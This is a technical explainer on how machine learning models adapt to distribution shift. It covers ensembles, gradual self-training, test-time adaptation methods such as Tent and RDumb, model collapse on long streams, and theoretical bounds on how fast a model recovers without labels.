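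When labels arrive after each prediction, the learner can follow any kind of shift, but the convexity assumption doesn't hold for deep networks. Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, propose an *accuracy-weighted ensemble* that treats the learner as a black box.

The method trains several copies of the learner, each on data from a different starting time. The starting times cover long and short stretches of the past, and the number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of $T$. If the distribution has been stable since some shift, at least one active copy has provably trained only on data from after that shift, and on at least a quarter of that data.

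To find the good copies, the method sets aside some labelled examples at each step and measures every copy's accuracy on them. It uses Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling rule to choose how far back to look. Because it compares windows only for a few trained copies, it avoids the computationally intensive search over the whole class. It then averages the copies' outputs, weighted by estimated accuracy, and uses this average or the best single copy, whichever has scored higher.

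If the distribution has been stable for $r$ steps, with $m$ held-out examples per step, choosing among the models adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{mr}$ to the error of the best available model. With 100 held-out examples per step, the added error is 0.1 after one step and 0.02 after 25, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Baby, Han and their colleagues tested the ensemble on three Wild-Time datasets with five ways of updating a network, including plain fine-tuning. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the same learner alone. The older method is a 2015 scheme that also combines copies of a black-box learner.

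| Task | Accuracy-weighted ensemble | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | +0.55 to +3.24 | −6.16 to −2.98 |
| Topic of a news headline | +0.70 to +1.10 | −0.70 to +0.71 |
| Subject of a research paper | +0.13 to +1.67 | −3.97 to −1.16 |

The gains are small but consistent, at 1.83, 0.72 and 0.56 points for plain fine-tuning. Achieving them requires computation to train several networks and storage for the held-out examples.

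### What a low average can hide

Average regret can be low even if the model does badly for a long time after every shift. Suppose a stream of a million messages has eight sudden shifts, each of which changes some model's risk by 1, the maximum. The budget $V_T$ is then 8, and the best rate for convex risks, $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, gives a regret of 20,000 if the constant is 1. That is an average of 0.02 per message, or two extra mistakes per hundred. But an excess error of 25 percentage points over the 10,000 messages after each shift would give the same total.

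When a stream is longer but has the same number of shifts, average regret falls, but bad stretches can last longer. With the same eight shifts in a billion messages, average regret falls to 0.002, while each bad stretch can last a million messages. The recommended time between restarts also grows, from about 2,500 messages to 250,000. If a learner refits on everything since its last restart, a shift late in that period leaves it with mostly outdated data until the next restart.

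The variation budget doesn't distinguish eight sudden shifts from a slow drift with the same total. Under slow drift, the regret may be spread evenly over the whole stream, in which case an average of 0.02 fairly describes what users experience. But a hospital that has just bought a new scanner faces a sudden shift, and the first thousand images matter more to it than the yearly average. Zhou and colleagues criticise regret for this reason and measure recovery time instead.

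The accuracy-weighted ensemble's guarantee limits the excess error at each step, which is a stricter target than dynamic regret. The ensemble still offers little protection at the moment of a sudden shift, because its weights are based on data from before the shift. In the Wild-Time experiments, it sometimes did worse than the original learner at such steps, then improved again shortly afterwards.

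## Can a model recover by itself, without labels?

Labels often arrive late or not at all, but a model can still adapt to the inputs it receives. Zhang (2020), in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift*, gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". If the writer's other 2s have no loops, it is probably an "a". This reasoning assumes that each person writes a character consistently. Unlabelled inputs are useless without some assumption of this kind, as the example with odd and even points showed.

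### Self-training in small steps

In *self-training*, a model predicts labels for new inputs and then trains on these *pseudo-labels* as if they were correct. If most pseudo-labels are right, fitting a simple rule to all of them can correct some of the wrong ones. After a large shift, most may be wrong, and training on them then reinforces the model's mistakes.

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) divided a large shift into small ones. They trained a classifier to predict gender from high-school portraits, using 2,000 labelled photos taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. *Gradual self-training* works through 14,000 unlabelled photos from the years in between, in date order. At each stage, the current model labels the next group of photos, discards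 the 10% it is least confident about, and trains on the rest. The table also gives results for handwritten digits, where the source digits are upright and the target digits are rotated by almost 60 degrees.

| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on target images only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
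| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

Gradual self-training recovered about 9 of the 23 points of accuracy lost on the portraits. Self-training on the same photos all at once recovered less than half as much, so the order of the photos mattered as well as the extra data.

A small example shows why. Class A fills the interval from −2 to −1 and class B the interval from 1 to 2, so a cutoff at 0 separates them with a margin of 1. Every point then moves 0.8 to the right at each step. After one step, the cutoff at 0 still labels every point correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to the middle of the new gap, at 0.8. With retraining at every step, the cutoff reaches 2.4 after three steps and still makes no mistakes. The original cutoff would now put every point in class B, so self-training directly on these data would start with every class A point mislabeled.

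### How errors compound

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for one step of this process. Let $L_t$ be the model's loss at step $t$, counting points inside the margin as partly wrong, and let $1/R$ be the width of the margin. With $n$ unlabelled examples per step,

$$L_{t+1} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_t + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the furthest any point has to move to turn a class's old distribution into its new one, and $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any model in the model family could reach on the new data. The bound requires $\rho$ to be smaller than the margin, class frequencies to stay the same, and inputs not to be too large on average. For the bound to be useful over many steps, some linear classifier must also separate the classes well at every step. This classifier can differ between steps, so the rule linking inputs to labels may change.

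The factor in front of $L_t$ is at least 2, even for a tiny shift. Over $T$ steps, with unlimited unlabelled data and a starting loss of $\alpha_0$, the bound becomes

$$L_T \le \left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{T+1}\alpha_0$$

If the starting loss is 0.1%, this bound reaches at least 51% after eight steps and guarantees nothing after nine. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss roughly doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%, so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. Self-training can hurt even when nothing has shifted, but the loss then grows at most linearly.

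Stronger assumptions can keep the error from growing exponentially. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the centres move slowly and the first classifier is nearly optimal, gradual self-training with unlimited data finds the best classifier at every step. The clouds must stay far enough apart, because otherwise a small movement could not be told from a swap of the two classes using the inputs alone. In 2022 Haoxiang Wang, Bo Li and Han Zhao proved a tighter bound under different assumptions. It adds two terms to the starting error, one proportional to the total distance the distribution travels and the other proportional to $T/\sqrt n$, so the bound grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

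Self-training also needs something that makes the model change, since its predictions already match the labels it produces. Kumar and colleagues used regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Without it, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits. More data did not close the gap. Replacing firm pseudo-labels with probabilities also lowered accuracy, to 80.1% on the portraits and 44.1% on the digits.

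The type of gradual change matters too. In another version of the digit experiment, the intermediate data contained a growing share of fully rotated digits, and none at angles in between. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5%, about the same as self-training directly on the target data. When old and new data arrive side by side, as they do for the news reader Kate, the change may therefore be gradual without giving the model any easier cases to learn from.

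### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each channel (the output of one learned filter) in two steps:

$$\bar x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\,\bar x + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ normally come from the training data, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clear photos, but fog lowers these to 6 and 2. A value of 8 is high for a foggy photo, but normalizing it with the stored statistics gives −0.5, which is below average, while using statistics from the foggy photos gives +1. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on each batch of new inputs requires no labels or training.

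Researchers usually test such methods on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built the same way from smaller images in 10 and 100 classes.

### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a training step to re-estimated statistics. The entropy of a prediction that gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$ is

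$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and one split 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Confident predictions have low entropy and are more often correct, so Tent uses entropy as its proxy loss. For each batch, it recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, makes its predictions, and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy. The adjustment affects only later batches. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1% of the model's weights, and the rest stay fixed.

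A fourth approach adds an auxiliary task whose labels can be generated automatically, such as predicting the angle of a rotated picture. The model learns both tasks during the original training, then keeps training on the auxiliary task alone using the new inputs. This was the original meaning of "test-time training", a term that now also covers training on labelled examples. Unlike Tent, the method requires control over the original training. Improving too much on the auxiliary task can also make the model worse at the main one.

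The table gives the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured at the highest severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Auxiliary task | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| New normalisation statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Updating the normalisation statistics accounts for 23.5 points of Tent's 26.5-point improvement on CIFAR-10-C. Averaged over all severities of ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

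Tent failed on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, raising the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that also trained on labelled source data lowered the error to 38.7%. Training can also prepare a model to adapt. Zhang describes training models to adapt to one group of data at a time, such as one person's handwriting. On four image benchmarks, these models beat earlier methods both on average and on the worst group.

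### How adaptation goes wrong

Entropy does not depend on the true label, so lowering it can strengthen mistakes. For two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of the first class and $p$ its probability. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Gradient descent on the entropy therefore raises $z$ if $z$ is positive and lowers it if $z$ is negative. This makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts, whether or not that class is correct. In the extreme, a model can reach zero entropy by confidently assigning every input to the same class.

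Several methods try to prevent this. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that EATA skips uncertain inputs because its developers found that adapting to them can hurt. SAR looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). SHOT makes individual predictions confident while keeping the predicted classes varied. This discourages the model from assigning every input to one class, but it could do harm if one class really has become more common.

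Batches dominated by one class cause problems even without any training. If a batch contains only cats, a channel that responds to cats has a high mean, and subtracting that mean removes the evidence that the pictures show cats. This can easily happen with video, where consecutive frames look alike. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAME, a method that adjusts only the network's outputs. LAME had a higher average accuracy than the compared methods across a range of realistic scenarios. But it barely changes results on shuffled streams, and in later tests on ImageNet-C it was slightly less accurate than the unadapted model.

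Small batches give noisy statistics. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) notes that replacing the source statistics works best only when the batch is large enough. Networks that normalise each image separately avoid this problem. However, *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's results on such a network still varied considerably between batch sizes of 1 and 16, and much less between 16 and 128.

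### Collapse on long streams

Errors also accumulate, because each update starts from weights that earlier mistakes have changed. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark long enough to reveal this. Each stream has 7.5 million images and changes smoothly from one kind of damage to another, while the images stay equally difficult for an unadapted network. The researchers call a model *collapsed* when its accuracy falls below the unadapted network's.

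The table compares the methods' results on an older stream of 750,000 ImageNet-C images and on the new streams of medium difficulty. ETA is EATA without its penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New normalisation statistics | 31.5% | 27.9% |
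| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

On the shorter stream, ETA looked like one of the best methods. Re-estimating normalisation statistics was stable on both streams because it starts over with each batch.

RDumb restores all the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. These resets raise accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%, and RDumb matched or beat the more elaborate methods on every benchmark in the study. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 batches and then declines more slowly than it rose. On separate data, accuracy was similar with resets every 500 batches (46.0%), 1,000 batches (46.7%) and 2,000 batches (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125.

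EATA was the only earlier training method in the table that avoided collapse, but it did collapse with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% against 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb scored 50.2% with the same transformer. Resets limit the damage but don't always prevent it. On the hardest streams, one of the nine networks was less accurate with RDumb (8.0%) than without adaptation (9.3%).

Without labels, an operator may not notice that a model's accuracy has collapsed. Press and colleagues found that the weights grow continually under entropy minimisation, but grow explosively only after accuracy has already collapsed, which is too late to serve as a warning.

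### Averaged and fixed teachers

Another popular safeguard uses two copies of the model. The *student* learns from the predictions of the *teacher*, whose weights are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, usually 0.999. Averaging smooths out individual mistakes, but after $n$ steps the original weights make up only $\beta^n$ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then, the errors that the teacher was supposed to correct have built up in its own weights.

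*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a teacher that never changes ($\beta = 1$). The student learned to give the same answers as the teacher in one pair of experiments, and to match features from different versions of the same image in another.

| Student's task | Teacher | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | Press and colleagues' streams |
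|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Averaged | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Same answers | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Matching features | Averaged | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Matching features | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The unadapted model scored 18.0% on ImageNet-C and 16.8% on the long streams. Slowing the average to $\beta = 0.9999$ only postponed the decline. CoTTA then did better than it did with a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, but clearly worse by 100 repetitions.

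Resets and fixed teachers suit these benchmarks because each kind of damage is a separate departure from clean images, so the original model is a reasonable place to restart. When the data keep moving away from the source, the original model may be a poor place to restart. On the rotated digits, it was 32% accurate on the target, and self-training from it gained only one point. The model succeeded by building on each previous adaptation, which a reset would have erased. An operator therefore has to judge whether the data are likely to stay close enough to the source for the original model to adapt to them, and unlabelled inputs may not be enough to tell.

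### Choosing settings without labels

Adaptation methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers normally choose by checking accuracy on labelled data. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) identifies choosing them without labels as a central difficulty, because each batch changes the model that handles the next one, so a poor setting can do lasting damage. Even with the best settings, chosen using the test labels, none of the methods in the study handled every common type of shift.

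Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how well test-time adaptation methods perform when test labels are unavailable. They ran seven methods on five datasets and compared several ways of choosing the settings. The table gives Tent's accuracy.

| How the settings were chosen | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy on the new inputs | 5.3% | 1.5% |
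| Best accuracy on source data after adaptation | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled target images | 59.2% | 30.3% |
| Best accuracy on all target labels | 60.2% | 31.4% |
| No adaptation | 53.6% | 18.0% |

Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy selects collapsed models, because they are the most confident. A hundred labels are too few to reliably distinguish two settings whose accuracy differs by one point, but they are easily enough to detect a collapse.

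Settings that work on a short stream can fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent scored 28.7% with settings chosen on another dataset and 60.4% with the best settings. Only MEMO, which adapts to each image separately and then resets, was robust to every way of choosing the settings, but it was about ten times slower than the other methods.

### Natural shifts and vision-language models

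Gains on artificially damaged images don't always carry over to natural shifts. In the same study, the unadapted model scored 54.7% on DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, drawings and other kinds of picture. Six of the seven methods scored lower, even with settings chosen using all the target labels. On the re-collected ImageNet, Tent, EATA and SAR gained at most about 0.2 points, although MEMO gained 4.5. A plausible explanation is that noise and fog change a network's channel statistics in a way that renormalising can reverse, while a drawing differs from a photograph in many other ways.

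Models such as CLIP can also adapt in other ways. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of texts such as "a photo of a cat". *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) distinguishes methods that adjust the text features from methods that store features of earlier test images and compare new images with them. TPT, an early method of the first kind, creates altered versions of one image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the text features to make their average prediction more confident. It starts over with each image, so errors can't accumulate.

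*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such methods under equal conditions. On ten specialised datasets, covering subjects such as flowers and aircraft, a small version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation, 57.8% with TPT and 59.4% with the best method. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, the corresponding averages were 40.7%, 43.8% and 44.9%. Methods that used earlier test images generally did better on the specialised datasets.

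Sheng and colleagues also ran the methods that adapt to one image at a time on SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss, to see whether methods developed for CLIP work on other models. On the specialised datasets, only TPT beat the unadapted SigLIP, by 0.2 points. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, the best method raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 72.4%, but about four-fifths of that gain came from ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Sheng and colleagues also report that raising accuracy often reduced trustworthiness, which they assessed with measures such as calibration and robustness.

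For language models, *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports strong improvements in question answering. It describes the resources needed to update large models and the choice of settings as unsolved problems. Both also limit adaptation on images.

### When the data don't wait

Most evaluations let a method finish adapting before the next batch arrives. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) instead delivered batches at a constant rate, set to match the speed of the unadapted network. A method that takes three times as long can adapt to only every third batch, and the most recently adapted model handles the others. Tent takes about three times as long as the unadapted network, MEMO 54 times, and a method that cleans each image with a diffusion model 810 times.

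The table gives average error rates at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, where the unadapted network's error was 82.0%.

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |

When data arrive at a constant speed, Tent keeps about four-fifths of its improvement, CoTTA falls behind normalisation alone, and SHOT (2020) overtakes SAR (2023). These runs reset the model before each new kind of damage, so they don't test for collapse. The penalty for slow methods depends on the hardware and the stream. Slower methods can keep up with a clinic that takes one scan every ten minutes, but not with a car's camera.

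## How fast can recovery without labels be?

Adaptation without labels sometimes restores most of a model's accuracy within a few hundred batches, but it can also leave the model unusable. Zhou and colleagues derived upper and lower limits on the number of steps recovery takes. That number depends mainly on how well the proxy loss agrees with the true loss and how much information each batch contains.

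### Recovery complexity

Suppose the distribution changes once, at step 1, and then stays the same. Let $\mathcal{E}_t$ be the model's excess risk at step $t$. The comparator is again the model that minimises the proxy loss within a fixed distance of the starting weights. The *recovery complexity* is the first step from which the excess risk stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ with high probability:

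$$\tau(\varepsilon,\delta) = \min\{t : P(\mathcal{E}_u > \varepsilon) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } u \ge t\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a spam filter has recovered once its error rate at each later step has at least a 95% probability of being within 2 percentage points of the comparator's. The definition limits the chance of failure at each step separately, so a recovered filter may still exceed the 2-point margin at one step in twenty.

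### Alignment and bias

The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $\ell$ be the model's true risk on the new data and $\psi$ its average proxy loss. Zhou and colleagues assume that, near the starting weights,

$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle \ge \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \zeta$$

The left side is positive when a small step that lowers the proxy loss also lowers the true loss. The *alignment* $\alpha > 0$ measures how strongly the proxy gradient points along the true gradient, and the *bias* $\zeta \ge 0$ allows for some disagreement between the two. If the proxy were the true loss, $\alpha$ would be 1 and $\zeta$ 0. The bias matters most near the best weights, where the true gradient is small.

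For example, a model might have a single weight $\theta$, a true loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a proxy gradient of $0.2\,\theta + 0.1$. If $\theta$ is above 0 or below −0.5, the true and proxy gradients have the same sign. Between −0.5 and 0 they have opposite signs, and gradient descent with the proxy moves $\theta$ to −0.5 although the true loss is lowest at 0.

The model sees only a noisy estimate of the proxy gradient. If one input gives an estimate with variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $B$ independent inputs has variance $\sigma^2/B$. Neighbouring inputs often resemble each other, as video frames do, and the variance is then up to $C$ times as large, where

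$$C = 1 + \frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}$$

Here $\varrho$ lies between 0 and 1 and limits how slowly the dependence between inputs fades. At $\varrho = 0.25$, $C$ is 5, so a batch of 64 inputs may contain no more information than 13 independent ones. At $\varrho = 0.81$, $C$ is 37, and the batch may contain less information than two independent inputs.

### An upper bound from one step

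The upper bound is for plain gradient descent on the proxy loss, with one step of size $\eta$ per batch. It rests on an inequality for a single step, which has a short derivation. If the true loss is smooth, with curvature at most $L$, a step along the estimated proxy gradient $\hat g$ changes it by at most

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell,\hat g\rangle + \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\|\hat g\|^2$$

On average $\hat g$ equals $\nabla\psi$, so the alignment assumption limits the left-hand term to at most $-\eta\alpha\|\nabla\ell\|^2 + \eta\zeta$. Zhou and colleagues also assume that $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$ is at least $2\mu$ times the excess risk, which means that the true loss has no plateaus far above its minimum. If no average gradient is longer than $G$, the mean squared length of $\hat g$ is at most $v = \sigma^2C/B + G^2$. Writing $q$ for $2\eta\alpha\mu$ and $e_t$ for the expected excess risk at step $t$,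 this gives

$$e_t \le (1-q)\,e_{t-1} + \eta\left(\zeta + \tfrac12 L\eta v\right)$$

Each step shrinks the excess risk by a constant factor, then adds a little for bias and noise. Repeating the step gives

$$e_t \le (1-q)^{t-1}\,e_1 + \frac{\zeta + \tfrac12 L\eta v}{2\alpha\mu}$$

Smaller steps reduce the noise term but slow the recovery. To keep the noise below the target, the step size must be proportional to $\alpha B\varepsilon/C$. Each step then removes a share of the excess risk proportional to $\alpha^2B\varepsilon/C$, and recovery takes at most about

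$$\frac{C}{B\alpha^2\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $\Delta$ limits the size of the shift, measured as the average distance that examples have to move. Halving the alignment quadruples the time, because a poorly aligned proxy makes less progress per step and also requires smaller steps. The size of the shift matters only through the logarithm.

This formula for the time leaves out constants, including a large factor of $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta = 0.05$. That factor appears because the proof uses Markov's inequality to convert an average into a probability.

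The theorem also requires $BG^2 \le \sigma^2C$. Gradients no longer than $G$ can't have a variance above $G^2$, so unless $\sigma^2$ overstates the noise, the effective batch size $B/C$ can be at most 1, which excludes ordinary shuffled batches. The restriction probably comes from the proof, which treats the average gradient as if it always had its maximum length, even near the minimum.

### A lower bound for all proxy-gradient methods

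To show that no method can be much faster, Zhou and colleagues construct two possible worlds. After the shift, the best value of a single weight is either 0 or $D$, and the loss is half the squared distance from it. The average proxy gradients in the two worlds differ by $\alpha D$, and each batch measures the gradient with variance $\sigma^2C/B$. Telling the worlds apart therefore takes about $\sigma^2C/(B\alpha^2D^2)$ batches. If $D$ is $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ and there is no bias, no weight has excess risk below $\varepsilon$ in both worlds, so the method can't recover reliably until it knows which world it is in. Substituting this distance gives a time proportional to $C/(B\alpha^2\varepsilon)$. With bias, the lower bound is of order

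$$\frac{C}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha\left(\sqrt{\zeta+2\alpha\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\zeta}\right)^2}$$

When the bias is small, the two bounds therefore agree up to constants and the logarithm. In this theory, if the proxy gradient is as noisy as the true one, recovery takes $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs without labels as with them, or 25 times as many when $\alpha$ is 0.2.

The lower bound covers only methods that learn about the new data through noisy proxy gradients. For example, it doesn't apply to Bai and colleagues' method for pure label shift, which uses a classifier's predictions to obtain an unbiased estimate of the true risk instead of relying on a misaligned proxy.

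### What the simulation tests

Zhou and colleagues simulated a single weight whose best value jumps from 0 to 3. The loss starts at 4.5 and has to fall to about 1. The table gives the number of steps recovery takes with batches of 16, averaged over 100 runs.

| Alignment $\alpha$ | Lower bound | Measured time | Upper-bound formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.0 | 322 | 311.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 77 | 78.0 |
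| 0.2 | 4.1 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.1 |

The measured times follow the predicted $1/\alpha^2$ closely. Two of them exceed the upper-bound formula, which is possible because the formula leaves out the constants.

Much of this pattern may come from the step size, which the proof makes proportional to $\alpha$. With a step size equal to $\alpha$ and no noise or bias, the loss would reach 1 after 301, 75, 19 and 3 steps, nearly the same result. The simulation confirms that gradient descent behaves as the formula predicts, but the claim that nothing could be much faster depends on the proof of the lower bound.

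Larger batches reduced the number of steps needed for recovery but not the number of inputs. At $\alpha = 0.2$, recovery took 323.5 steps with single inputs (about 324 inputs) and 6 steps with batches of 64 (384 inputs). Larger batches therefore don't help users who are harmed by each wrong prediction.

### Does bias prevent recovery?

Zhou and colleagues argue that bias creates an error floor, meaning excess risk that more time cannot reduce, and they see signs of it in the lower bound. But as $\varepsilon$ falls to zero, that bound approaches the finite value $C/(4B\alpha\zeta)$. To imply a floor, it would have to become infinite. More bias also weakens the bound. At $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, raising $\zeta$ from 0 to 0.01 makes it about 100 times smaller.

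The paper also concludes that no algorithm can guarantee recovery if $\zeta/(\alpha\mu)$ is greater than $\varepsilon\delta/2$. The proof of the upper bound works when the ratio is at most $\varepsilon\delta/2$, but nothing shows that recovery requires this.

The paper's assumptions rule out such a floor. It assumes that the proxy loss curves upwards around its minimum, so gradient descent with shrinking step sizes gets arbitrarily close to that minimum. The comparator is the model at that minimum, so the excess risk goes to zero, although the number of steps may grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. In the example with one weight, the weight settles at −0.5 and the model matches the comparator exactly.

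The floor exists if the comparator is the best model for the true loss. In the example, the true loss is 0.125 at −0.5, and its minimum is 0. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) derives almost the same one-step inequality with the true minimum as comparator. If the gradient has a constant error of length $b$, the paper's bound on the excess risk settles at $b^2/(2\mu)$ plus a noise term that smaller steps can reduce. Dividing the example's proxy gradient by 0.2 gives the true gradient plus 0.5, so $b^2/(2\mu)$ is 0.125, exactly the true loss at −0.5. The paper also shows that without enough curvature, a biased gradient can push a model away from the minimum forever.

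### Tent on damaged images

To test the theory on real networks, Zhou and colleagues ran Tent and used labels to measure how closely the entropy gradient aligned with the gradient of the true loss. The table gives averages over the 15 kinds of image damage.

| Benchmark | Measured alignment | Accuracy gain from Tent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.066 | 22.96 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.705 | 14.13 |
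| ImageNet-C | 0.171 | 14.66 |

Alignment was positive on all three, and Tent helped with every kind of damage. The paper states that stronger alignment goes with larger gains, but in these results CIFAR-10-C has the weakest alignment and the largest gain.

A likely reason is that most of Tent's gain comes from its new normalisation statistics, not its gradient steps. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10-C. At the highest severity, the unadapted network was 56.49% accurate, new normalisation statistics alone raised this to 79.56%, and full Tent reached 81.42%. The gradient steps, the only part that the theory describes, added less than 2 of the 25 points gained.

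Alignment is also hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the scale of the proxy loss. Doubling the proxy loss doubles both $\alpha$ and the size of the gradient noise, $\sigma$, so adaptation is no faster. Recovery time depends on $\alpha/\sigma$, but the table contains only $\alpha$.

The comparison within ImageNet-C is more informative. Zhou and colleagues reordered the images so that pictures of the same class arrived closer together.

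| Order of the images | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Kinds of damage with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak correlation | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Stronger correlation | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Strongest correlation | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

Tent lowered average accuracy only where the average alignment was negative, which supports the idea that agreement between the gradients decides whether adaptation works. But the theory predicts that correlation slows recovery by increasing $C$, whereas in the experiment it changed the sign of $\alpha$, which the theory assumes to be positive. The proof also assumes that each batch's gradient matches, on average, the gradient for the whole distribution, which isn't true when a batch contains mostly cats.

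The assumption that the proxy curves upwards is also doubtful. For a single two-class prediction, entropy curves upwards in the log-odds only when the model is more than about 82% confident, and it keeps falling as confidence rises, so it has no minimum. The average entropy over many inputs can have a minimum, for instance when a cutoff lies in the gap between two well-separated classes, but nobody has shown that this holds for the weights of a large network. The theory also assumes that the weights stay in the region where its conditions hold, so it doesn't cover the collapse that Press and colleagues observed on long streams.

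### From one shift to a whole stream

A deployed model may face many shifts. Zhou and colleagues call a problem *$(\varepsilon,\rho)$-learnable* if some method keeps the excess risk below $\varepsilon$ at all but an expected share $\rho$ of the steps. Suppose $K$ shifts divide a stream of $T$ steps into $K+1$ stretches, and the model needs $\tau$ steps to recover in each. At worst, it misses the target throughout every recovery period and with probability $\delta$ at all other steps, so

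$$\rho \le \delta + \frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, nine shifts, a recovery time of 100 steps and a stream of 10,000 steps, the recovery periods take up 10% of the stream. The excess risk is then above its limit at most 15% of the time on average. If shifts came ten times as often, the recovery periods could fill the whole stream, and the formula would give no guarantee.

The theorem also covers gradual drift by approximating the changing distribution with a staircase, which stays fixed until the true distribution has moved more than $\Delta/2$ away and then jumps to the current one. If the true distribution travels a total distance $V$, the staircase has at most about $2V/\Delta$ jumps. A smaller $\Delta$ makes the staircase follow the drift more closely but requires more recoveries.

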